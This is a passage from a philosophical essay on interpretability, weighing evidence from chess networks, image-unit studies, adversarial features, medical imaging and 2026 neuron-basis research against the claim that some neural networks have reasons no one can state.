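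Ian Ground defends a view much closer to the no-content reading in *Black Boxes, Beetles and Beasts* (2025), a chapter of *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence, Volume I*. In a symbolic program that assesses loans, some variable stands for a fact about the applicant, and a person could follow the same inferential steps as the machine. Ground contrasts this with convolutional classification networks. Engineers can describe the weights and training of such a network, but if a bank using one explains a refusal by saying that the applicant failed to meet criteria A, B and C, the explanation is false. Ground argues that, in some senses of "why", there is no answer to why the network gave its result. He thinks this is part of what it is to be such a system, and that philosophers who follow Wittgenstein should be "intensely relaxed" about it.

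It is doubtful that a system's internal features cannot be described as beliefs or reasons just because it is a neural network. Nobody gave the Othello network a variable for square e4, but training produced a state that served as one. Othello networks of that kind are not convolutional, but it is hard to see why convolution should make the difference. Ground could reply that representing a few recognisable facts along the way doesn't make the whole process an inference. A network might represent every tile on the board correctly and still choose its move by steps that no player would accept as reasoning. That may well be true of a particular network, but we would have to examine the network to find out, and a claim about what such networks are by nature should not depend on the result.

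### Learning a machine's concept

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat people's concepts as fixed, as the discussion so far has done, because machines have concepts that people lack and could learn. The paper mentions the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which strong players found very surprising. AlphaGo went on to win the game. It may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human player had a concept for. If so, nobody has yet worked out what the pattern was.

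Researchers have tried to teach people such patterns in chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compare positions that illustrate a possible concept with positions that don't, and search for a direction along which the first group always scores higher, using as few units as possible. If a position that illustrates the concept gives outputs of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 on three units, and its counterpart gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5, the first unit is enough to tell this pair apart, but the direction must also work for all the other pairs.

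Most directions found this way would be useless, so Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that were teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another AI system improved after learning from examples of it, and novel if it contained information not found in human games. They also amplified concepts inside AlphaZero to test their effect on its play, which gives evidence about whether AlphaZero uses the concepts as well as what information they contain.

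The pupils were four top grandmasters who had each won a world championship title of some kind. They first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried more puzzles of the same sort. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

With so few puzzles, two or three extra solutions change a player's score noticeably. Schut and colleagues also don't describe a control group. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts or something more general, such as that AlphaZero's solution is often the move a human would dismiss. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped distinguish these explanations.

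Still, the result counts against the no-access reading as a general claim about unfamiliar features. A direction in AlphaZero's activity looks at least as hard to understand as f, and people seem to have learned something from a few such directions by studying examples. The result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the ones they couldn't teach to another machine. AlphaZero also isn't a proper black box, since the intentional stance works on strong chess programs.

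There may be many more such concepts to learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different chess network, with 270 million parameters, that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. For a yes-or-no concept with equally many examples of each, guessing would achieve 50 per cent. The deeper layers may contain patterns like those that the grandmasters studied, or patterns that nobody could learn, and a test for human concepts can't distinguish between these possibilities.

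A grandmaster who finds the right move may be unable to say what the puzzles had in common. Premise 3 is about what people can state, so a skill they can't put into words leaves it partly intact. Hewitt and colleagues propose creating the missing words. Chess players use "fork" and "pin" to describe positions briefly, and new words could do the same for what machines recognise. To show how this might work, the researchers added invented words to a language model. A language model turns every word into a list of numbers, and they trained only the lists for the new words, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Two of the words expressed human ideas about how long the model's answers should be and how much they should vary. A third stood for the model's own concept of a good answer. People can learn what that concept covers by using the word in a request and reading the response.

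A new name guarantees very little by itself, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Cappelen and Dever joked that introducing the letter S had made their ungraspable property expressible in English. But learning to apply a name can let people give reasons they couldn't give before. Folk psychology does not limit what can follow "believes that". A radiologist can believe that a tumour has a spiculated edge and give this as a reason for ordering a biopsy, although most patients have never heard the word. If people learned to recognise what f responds to and called it "fleeching", they could ask whether the classifier answered "dog" because it took the picture to be fleeched. Premise 3 would then be true of f today and false later, as the present-tools reading allows.

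The method is much easier to apply to a language model than to the dog classifier, which has no vocabulary to extend. Some features may not be worth naming. Hewitt and colleagues observe that nobody has a word for the exact placement of the chairs around a particular table, because people would hardly ever use it. They concede that people could perhaps describe any machine concept in existing words, at sufficient length. If so, the no-content reading would have very little support. But if f occurs in one network and responds to a scattered set of pictures, a full description of it might run to many pages, and a refused applicant given those pages would be in much the same position as Lucie watching the numbers.

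## Which learned image features people can put into words

Experiments are needed to find out how many features in a trained image network resemble f and how many resemble "fur" or "grass". Premises 2 and 3 of Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument depend on the answer. Premise 2 is that some working networks base their outputs on features like f, and premise 3 is that nobody can put the content of such features in mentalistic terms. The experiments use two standards that are easy to confuse. Under the first, a word must fit the pictures that give a hidden unit its highest outputs. Under the second, which is much harder to meet, the word must let people predict the unit's output for pictures they have never seen.

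### Matching units to words

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the search for words that fit. They assembled a large collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. They then ran the pictures through several convolutional networks. A unit in such a network repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture, so its output is a map of where it responds. For each unit, Bau and colleagues kept the strongest half per cent of its responses and compared that area with the area marked for each concept:

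score = area in both / area in either

Each unit received the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If a unit's area and the area marked "dog" are each 100 pixels, they need to share only 8 pixels to pass. Where dogs are rare, that overlap is still far better than chance, but the other 92 pixels of the unit's area lie on something else.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained here to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. In a previous study, people had written short phrases for its units after looking at the pictures each responded to most. New raters saw 15 such pictures per unit, with the areas that activated it most highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them.

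| Layer | Units | Units with a human phrase that raters accepted | Share of those units whose automatic label raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 71% |

In the last of these layers, 194 of the 256 units (76 per cent) had an acceptable human phrase, and about 138 of them also had an acceptable automatic label. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the same work, reports that 114 of the 194 responded to objects, 23 to textures, 21 to scenes and the rest to parts, colours and materials. In the first layer, nearly all of the describable units responded to colours or textures.

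Raters accepted no phrase for about a quarter of the units in layer 5. These units are natural candidates for features like f, though some may have responded to things people could recognise but didn't think of. The automatic method is similarly limited because it can only use the concepts on its list.

Two acceptable labels for the same unit can also disagree. The automatic method labeled one unit in layer 4 a crosswalk detector, while a person had described it as responding to horizontal lines. A picture of a window blind, which has horizontal lines but no crosswalk, might have shown which description was better. But the raters saw only pictures that the unit responded to strongly, so their approval shows that a label fits those pictures, not that it predicts how the unit responds to others.

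Bau and colleagues also randomly mixed the outputs of the 256 units in layer 5, so that each new feature was a weighted sum of all the old ones. With just two units, one for fur and one for grass, the new features might be 0.7 × fur + 0.7 × grass and 0.7 × grass − 0.7 × fur. The mixing loses no information, because the rest of the network can undo it and give exactly the same answers. But the number of different concepts that matched a feature fell by 80 per cent.

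A network can therefore work just as well with features that have no names. This supports premise 2, since good performance doesn't rule out features like f. It also makes premise 3 harder to establish, because a feature that looks as odd as f might be a mixture of things that do have names. Someone who worked out how to separate them could then describe the feature.

### Units that affect the answer

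A unit's label helps explain the network's answer only if the unit affects that answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020) tested for such effects in VGG-16, a larger convolutional network trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene. They removed units by setting their outputs to zero, then measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others.

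For ski resorts, the four units in the last convolutional layer whose removal reduced accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, on a test where guessing would give 50. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 per cent. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. The pattern was similar for the other kinds of scene.

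So experiments support the claim that this network answered "ski resort" partly because it detected snow. This claim also comes close to giving a reason. The network's answer depends on a unit that responds to snow at one place in the picture, and such a unit carries something like the proposition "there is snow here", rather than the concept alone, which Chalmers found insufficient.

Units that mattered for recognizing many kinds of scene were easier to match to concepts than units that mattered for only one kind or none. Günther and Kasirzadeh's dog classifier answers only "dog" or "no dog", so it may contain fewer nameable units than the networks in these studies. If so, it would be a better candidate for a proper black box than most image networks that researchers have examined.

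### Whether the label predicts the output

One unit in VGG-16 responded to airplanes, although the training data had no labels for them. Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. By checking only whether the unit's output was above a threshold, they told airplanes from other things with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent (the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else).

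A new picture of an airplane will probably give a high output, but only 2 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet are airplanes. Suppose the output were above the threshold for 85.6 per cent of airplanes and not above it for 85.6 per cent of other pictures. Among 1,000 pictures, one from each category, it would then be above the threshold for about 2 airplanes and 144 other things. The label "airplane" would not describe the causes of nearly all the high outputs.

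Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people can predict what a unit responds to. They chose 767 units at random from nine image networks and recruited more than 1,900 people online. For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that produced very high outputs from the unit and nine that produced very low ones, then chose which of two new pictures produced the higher output. The study collected more than 130,000 answers.

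People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time, for all nine networks. If they sometimes knew the answer and otherwise guessed, then the share k of answers that they knew satisfies

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.8

so k is 0.6. People could apparently work out something about most units. But in this version of the test, the two new pictures were also taken from the extremes of the unit's range.

Zimmermann and colleagues made the test slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing new pictures from around the 99th percentile of the unit's outputs instead of the very top. Performance dropped sharply, and further still at the 95th percentile. Participants who had seen artificial pictures, generated by computer to maximize the unit's output, did little better than chance even at the 99th percentile. The units people found easiest in the first version weren't reliably the ones they could still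 predict in the harder versions.

This comparison could have been unfair if units behaved differently at the top of their output range. Zimmermann and colleagues checked and found that the outputs tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme values. More likely, people had learned what the pictures that produce a unit's highest outputs looked like without learning what the unit computes. Most pictures produce outputs that aren't extreme, and those outputs also contribute to the network's answer.

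Participants did not have to say what they had noticed. Some may have chosen correctly without being able to say why, like the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, so the scores measure performance on an easier task than premise 3 requires.

Larger networks were no easier to predict. The nine networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million pictures instead of about 1 million. In 2023, the two newest designs were slightly harder to predict than GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, have since argued that newer designs are much easier to interpret.

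### Patterns that people do not see

Some features predict the right answer on ordinary pictures even though people cannot see them. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used such changes to build a training set in which only invisible patterns carried the right information.

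1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, including dogs, cats and trucks.
2. For each training picture they chose a target category at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. They changed the pixels, within a strict limit, in whatever way made the classifier most confident that the picture showed a cat.
4. They labelled the altered picture "cat". To a person it still looked exactly like a dog with the wrong label.
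5. They trained a new network on these altered pictures alone, then tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3 per cent, which suggests that the invisible changes were more than glitches in the first classifier. If they had been only glitches, the network should have learned nothing useful from pictures of dogs, ships and frogs with seemingly random labels, and scored about 10 per cent.

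Ilyas and colleagues then made the task harder by using a fixed target for each category. All dog pictures might be labelled "cat", and all cat pictures "horse". A network that relied on visible appearance would learn that things that look like cats are horses, and would get nearly every normal picture wrong. They repeated both versions of the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a simplified form of ImageNet.

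| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's experiment, the new network had learned to associate the visible appearance of a normal cat picture with "horse" and the picture's invisible pattern with "cat". On CIFAR-10, it used the invisible patterns to classify more than 40% of normal pictures correctly.

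Ilyas and colleagues define the features involved mathematically. Let y be 1 for a dog and −1 for anything else, and let g be a feature, scaled so that its average over all the pictures is 0 and its typical size is 1. Then

usefulness = average of y · g(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest y · g(x + δ), over all permitted small changes δ

A feature is useful if its usefulness is above zero, and robust if its robust usefulness is also above zero. Suppose a fur detector always gives 1 or −1 and agrees with the label for 80 per cent of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If no permitted change can move it by more than 0.1, its robust usefulness is at least 0.5. Another feature might agree with the label for 90 per cent of pictures, which gives a usefulness of 0.8, but move by 1.5 in the wrong direction after a permitted change. Its robust usefulness is then −0.7. Ordinary training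 does not favour the fur detector over this fragile feature, because the fragile feature predicts better on normal pictures.

A feature can be this fragile if it adds up small contributions from many pixels. In a grey picture with 1,200 pixels, hardly anyone would notice if each pixel became lighter or darker by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. But these changes could add 1,200 × 0.005 = 6 to the weighted sum of a unit whose weights are all 1 or −1, if each change had the same sign as its pixel's weight.

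Ilyas and colleagues discuss objections by two other researchers. Gabriel Goh found that the random-target pictures contain a little visible information about their new labels, which accounts for a small part of the score. This can't explain the result with fixed targets, where the visible information would lead the network to the wrong label. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern, so a network trained on them does not learn to classify normal pictures. Some adversarial examples are therefore glitches, but this doesn't undermine the evidence for useful patterns in the original experiment.

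The experiment is strong evidence that trained networks learn predictive features that people don't see. It doesn't show how often those features decide the answer on a normal picture, where the ears and fur usually indicate the same answer. Premise 2 requires that they decide many answers. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that mostly excluded the fragile features, and a network trained on it still classified normal pictures well. So with extra work, engineers can build an image classifier that largely does without them.

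As for premise 3, Ilyas and colleagues describe the patterns as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but brittleness does not imply incomprehensibility. A faint watermark in a photograph can be invisible at a glance and easy to destroy, yet anyone who has increased the contrast can describe it in a few words. The experiment establishes that these patterns are hard to see and gives some reason to suspect that they are also hard to describe.

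Networks with different designs also appear to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the fixed-target pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also, when trained normally, the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original classifier. A name for such a pattern could therefore be useful for more than one network, so it is more worth inventing than a name for a feature found in only one.

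### Features or artefacts

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) accepts that these patterns are more than quirks of one training set, since they help networks classify new pictures. People may fail to recognise the patterns because human eyes aren't sharp enough, or because people can't take in very fine patterns that extend across a whole picture. But Buckner also considers that some may be artefacts, meaning that they come partly from how a network processes pictures and not only from the things pictured.

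An artefact can still be informative. On an ultrasound scan, a gallstone blocks the sound and leaves a dark streak behind it. The streak doesn't exist in the patient's body, but doctors look for it because it is a good sign of a stone. They call it an "acoustic shadow" and can give it as a reason for their diagnosis. If the patterns in the dog classifier turned out to be artefacts, someone might be able to name them in the same way.

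The distinction matters more for deciding when to trust a feature. A doctor who knows how the streak arises knows that it depends on sound, so she won't expect it on an X-ray. Nobody has a comparable account of the invisible patterns in CIFAR-10, so it is hard to say whether those patterns will still work with a new camera or a different file compression method.

People may also have more access to such patterns than they realise. Buckner discusses an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed how a computer would label them. For most of the images, they chose the computer's label much more often than they would have by chance. People can therefore sometimes predict a network's mistakes, though presumably only when the image contains something they can see, unlike the tiny changes that Ilyas and colleagues made.

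*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) puts less weight on the data. It attributes adversarial examples to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. The combinations overlap, so a small push toward one feature also affects others. If this is right, an invisible pattern may be a side effect of storing several ordinary features together. This explanation also has to account for why a new network can learn from the patterns. Perhaps networks trained on similar pictures develop similar overlaps.

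### Race in X-rays and sex in retinal photographs

The changes in the CIFAR-10 experiment were artificial, but experts can also miss a signal in real medical images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans. Radiologists generally believe that this is almost impossible.

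Gichoya and colleagues measured success by the probability that a network gives a higher score for, say, "Black" to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On three large collections of chest X-rays, this probability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for Black patients. It was still at least 0.96 when they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another.

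Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using. Ordinary statistical models given only the suspected clues did much worse than the networks given the X-rays. Body-mass index gave a score of 0.55, and diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build together gave 0.65. When the researchers removed the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density, the networks still scored about 0.95. However, a network trained on patients with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, so disease may matter more than the other figures suggest.

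Degrading the X-rays had surprisingly little effect on the networks' performance. When Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine detail, the networks still did well on images that the radiologists in the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. Blurred images gave scores between 0.64 and 0.72, and noisy ones between 0.74 and 0.80. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. In most cases, they did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole.

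A signal present nearly everywhere in a picture, in both fine detail and broad shapes, is hard to name because there is no one part to point to. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any image feature that explained the result. This is the best available example of what premise 3 describes, since experts proposed one ordinary description after another and none was enough. But the researchers altered the pictures and compared scores without testing what individual hidden units responded to, so they could have missed a nameable feature inside the networks.

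Other medical results make it riskier to generalize. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of ultrasound videos of the heart, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately but race less accurately, and that the race predictions did not carry over well to another hospital system. In that study, the networks seemed to infer race from familiar factors that differ between groups of patients. The signal in X-rays might likewise be a combination of many ordinary differences, each too weak to explain the result alone.

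A combination of features can be hard to describe even if every feature has a name. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure are among the best-understood measurements in medicine. If a model that uses such inputs has reasons that are hard to put into words, the difficulty must come from how it combines them.

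Gichoya and colleagues mention earlier networks that could predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. The networks used a feature that nobody could name, but people later learned, with training, to notice part of it and could then cite it. The present-tools reading of "proper" allows for such discoveries, but this case is hard to reconcile with a version of premise 3 that rules them out in advance.

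This doesn't mean that people will learn to see race in X-rays. Male and female bodies differ in known physical ways, including in the structure of the heart, so it isn't surprising that somebody found a visible difference in the eye. Race is largely a social category, as Gichoya and colleagues stress, and there may be no single physical difference to find. People also didn't learn to see everything that the retinal networks use. With more work, they might be able to name what they still miss, or it might resemble f.

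### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Until recently, most researchers who wanted to name features had given up on single units. The most famous reason was a unit in InceptionV1, an image network also known as GoogLeNet, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition could explain this, because a unit that takes part in many overlapping combinations will respond to many unrelated things.

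If superposition is the problem, researchers can try to undo the mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network. It represents the original network's activity as a sum of a few features from a long list, and training adjusts the list until the sums come close to that activity. Researchers then try to describe these features in words. Engineers developed this approach mainly for language models, but it works on any list of unit outputs, including those in an image classifier.

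However, the sums only approximate the original activity, and a small remainder can have large effects. Suppose that three units have outputs of 3, 1 and 0.4, and the autoencoder accounts for the first two with features called "fur" and "grass" but misses the third. It has captured about 98 per cent of the activity, measured by the squares of the outputs. But if a unit in the next layer weights the three outputs by 1, 1 and 20, its total is 3 + 1 + 8 = 12, and the labelled features supply only 4 of that.

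Sparse autoencoders can also find features in networks whose weights are still random. The overlaps between features may already exist in the data, or a random network may create them. Either way, a feature that an autoencoder finds may not be something the network learned, so researchers need to compare their results with those from an untrained network.

Some of what networks represent may not fit into a list of separate features. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that many quantities lie on smooth curves and surfaces in a network's activity. In image models, colours form surfaces organised by hue, saturation and lightness. An autoencoder might divide such a surface into dozens of features, one of which responds only to a slightly greyish orange. Each feature would be awkward to name, but the whole surface is easy to explain to anyone who has used a colour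 picker.

Breaking networks down completely into interpretable parts used to be the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the major groups working on the problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on work that can help with AI safety soon, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The reasons given are mostly about urgency, so the change is poor evidence that a complete breakdown is impossible.

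### The return to single neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that single units, which they call neurons, are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Most of their evidence comes from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's calculations can be described using as few of its own neurons as autoencoder features. Neurons also avoid the autoencoder's reconstruction error, because they are the network's own parts.

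Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026 on both image and language models, makes the boldest case. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job if their positive and negative outputs are treated separately. On this view, researchers misread the old evidence for superposition, and what looked like arbitrary mixtures usually had an underlying connection.

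The essay's result about image networks bears on premise 3. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design, which made its later layers overflow. He reports that ordinary improvements raised the share of easily interpreted neurons to between 99 and 100 per cent without enlarging the network or changing the training pictures. If that is right, features like f are common in some networks and nearly absent from others that do the same task. Whether a classifier is a proper black box could then depend on design choices that engineers made for other reasons.

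This appears to conflict with Zimmermann and colleagues, who found no advantage for newer designs and reasonable scores for GoogLeNet, the network whose last layer Cammarata describes as unreadable. But the measures differ. Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units from many layers and asked strangers to choose between two pictures. Calling a neuron easily interpretable is a judgement about whether its behaviour makes sense to somebody who studies it, so a neuron can pass either test and fail the other.

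*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, comes closer to testing prediction. The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron in a language model, and they report that these descriptions can be used to predict when the neurons fire. They also found that when they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons on each piece of text, in the parts of each layer that they tested, the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent.

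That figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test of 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more neurons. Even if every neuron has a clear label, an explanation that cites twenty times as many is harder for a person to follow.

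*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what a neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. It reports that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 helps to produce the word "John" in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel writer John. An automatic description of when this neuron fires does not mention "John". Judged only by the texts that activate it, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but its effect on the output is the same in both kinds of text.

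The example also shows how a reasonable label can miss what a neuron does. "Adds the word John" explains an answer far better than any summary of the texts in which the neuron is active. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, so their labels had predictive value, but they did worse than classifiers trained for the task on labelled examples.

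This method may not carry over well to image classifiers. A language model scores many thousands of words and parts of words, so a neuron's effect on the output can often be stated in words. A dog classifier outputs only a dog score, and a neuron's effect on that score can't show whether the neuron detects fur or computes f. Researchers would have to trace the neuron's effects on other hidden units instead, and those units would need interpreting too.

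Cammarata's claim about the last layer of improved image networks is therefore the most relevant of the 2026 findings, and others could check it with existing methods. They could show people pictures that give one of these neurons a moderately high output, as Zimmermann and colleagues did in their harder tests, and see whether the neuron's label still helps people choose the right picture.

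## What can be explained when no reasons can be given

The concept of a proper black box came out of a practical dispute about what people should demand of machines that make decisions about them. Zerilli and his three co-authors would accept reasons, as people do from one another. Günther and Kasirzadeh want an account of a network's design when nobody can state its reasons.

### One standard or two

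Zerilli and his co-authors begin by pointing out that we know little about how people make decisions. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons don't reveal what happened in the judge's brain, and psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own motives. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, even though that view may rest on an impression the judge couldn't put into words. Since we accept reasons from judges without inspecting their brains, Zerilli and his co-authors think it is inconsistent to insist on seeing the inner workings of a network. They would make the standard for explanations depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

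This argument supports the claim that brains and networks are about equally hard to follow. It doesn't show that both can supply reasons.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue for holding machines whose reasons are easy to state to a higher standard of transparency than people. Engineers can inspect and change a network far more easily than anyone can a brain, and they are more responsible for what they build than for what other people think. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably possible. If machines can reasonably be made more transparent than people, that principle requires more transparency from them.

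### The Boeing 737 Max

Their example is the Boeing stability system described earlier, which pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The belief that the aircraft was climbing predicts what the system did, but a system whose three sensors had all failed at once would have had the same belief. Only an account of the design reveals the mistake that engineers needed to correct, which was relying on a single sensor.

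Günther and Kasirzadeh add that, from the intentional stance, the system "decided" to crash the aircraft. That doesn't follow, because a driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is open may drive into a river without deciding to. The intentional stance gives a sensible account of the system's behaviour here, but omits what investigators most need to know.

The stability system would not be a proper black box even if it had worked correctly. Its input has obvious content, because the sensor's number represents the aircraft's angle even when the number is wrong. Engineers can also trace how the sensor's reading moves the aircraft's nose, so the system isn't a black box of any kind. The example shows that people sometimes need a design-level account even when they can easily attribute beliefs to a system.

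In his later paper, Zerilli agrees that people need design-level explanations to repair and prevent malfunctions. He claims only that reasons are often enough for judging whether a decision was justified. Crash investigators ask a different question, and even when a human pilot makes a fatal mistake, they look beyond the pilot's reasons to fatigue, training and the layout of the cockpit.

Günther and Kasirzadeh consider a human case of this kind. Some people with a neurological disorder swear involuntarily, and we explain this by the disorder, not by a desire to insult anyone. So explanations below the level of reasons matter for people too. But Günther and Kasirzadeh say that engineers can often provide such explanations for algorithms, while neuroscientists often can't for people. This is a modest double standard, since we want the same kind of explanation for both and accept less for people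 only because less is available.

### Four types of explanation

Zerilli and his co-authors borrowed the four types of explanation from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). Binns and colleagues chose types that work with any model and might satisfy European data protection law. They wrote explanations of each type for invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. For each type, the table shows the explanation a driver might receive after failing to qualify for the cheapest insurance, and an equivalent for the dog classifier.

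| Type | Driver | Dog classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | Your night driving counted against you | Pixel x₁ counted towards "dog" and x₂ against it |
| Sensitivity | With less night driving, you would have qualified | With x₂ at 0.5, the answer would have been "dog" |
| Case-based | A similar customer had an accident the following year | This is the most similar training picture |
| Demographic | 26 per cent of regular night drivers qualified | The network answers "dog" for 60 per cent of park pictures |

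All four explanations for the dog classifier could be true, but the first two do not give reasons, as the earlier calculation with f showed. In real image networks, the smallest change that alters the answer may be invisible and spread over the whole picture, as in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, so it does not help anyone to be told that changing every pixel by half a per cent would have changed the answer.

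Case-based explanations seem easier to understand when people can see a resemblance between the two pictures, but pictures with the same f may look nothing alike. If engineers instead choose the training picture that people find most similar, the network may have treated it quite differently.

The demographic explanation is the easiest to produce for a proper black box, since it requires only counting the network's answers, but it is also the furthest from a reason. When told what percentage of women had their accounts frozen, one participant in the study replied, "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with".

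Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a laboratory and ran two online experiments, with 325 and 65 people. The type of explanation affected how fair people thought a decision was mainly when they could compare several types. No real model made the decisions, and the researchers say they weren't testing whether explanations matched a model's logic. The study is therefore evidence about which explanations people accept, but it can't show that any of the four types captures a network's reasons.

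A sensitivity explanation can be useful even when the hidden feature is opaque, if people understand the inputs. They do in many decisions about people, whereas the dog classifier's inputs are pixels. Suppose a bank uses the same formula f for loans, with x₁ as the applicant's income and x₂ as their debts, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and lends when f is above 1. The bank would refuse an applicant with the values of picture A, and could truthfully say that reducing their debts from 0.6 to 0.5 would have changed the decision. The applicant can understand this and perhaps act on it, although f still has no everyday name. The opaque feature does limit how far anyone can generalise from the explanation, because the bank would still refuse an applicant with the values of picture B after the same reduction.

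### Saliency maps

When the inputs are pixels, researchers often try to give an approximate visual explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which a network's answer is most sensitive. One common method uses the backward calculation from training, but keeps the weights fixed and calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the answer's score. The more a pixel affects the score, the brighter it appears on the map.

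For the feature f, the slopes are 7f/x₁, −3f/x₂, f/x₄ and f/(3x₅). In picture A, where f is 0.66, they are about 5.2, −3.3, 1.1 and 1.8, and the slopes for the other 1,196 pixels are zero. If f determines the answer, the map is a black rectangle with four bright dots. It accurately shows the effects of tiny changes, but it doesn't show why those four pixels should indicate a dog.

Maps of real networks can be more misleading because the highlighted areas often look meaningful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a dog with two essentially identical maps, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first might conclude that the network had recognised the dog's face, but the second map highlights the face just as strongly as evidence for a flute. As Rudin puts it,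 the map shows where a network is looking, but it doesn't show how the network uses that part of the image.

### Local surrogate models

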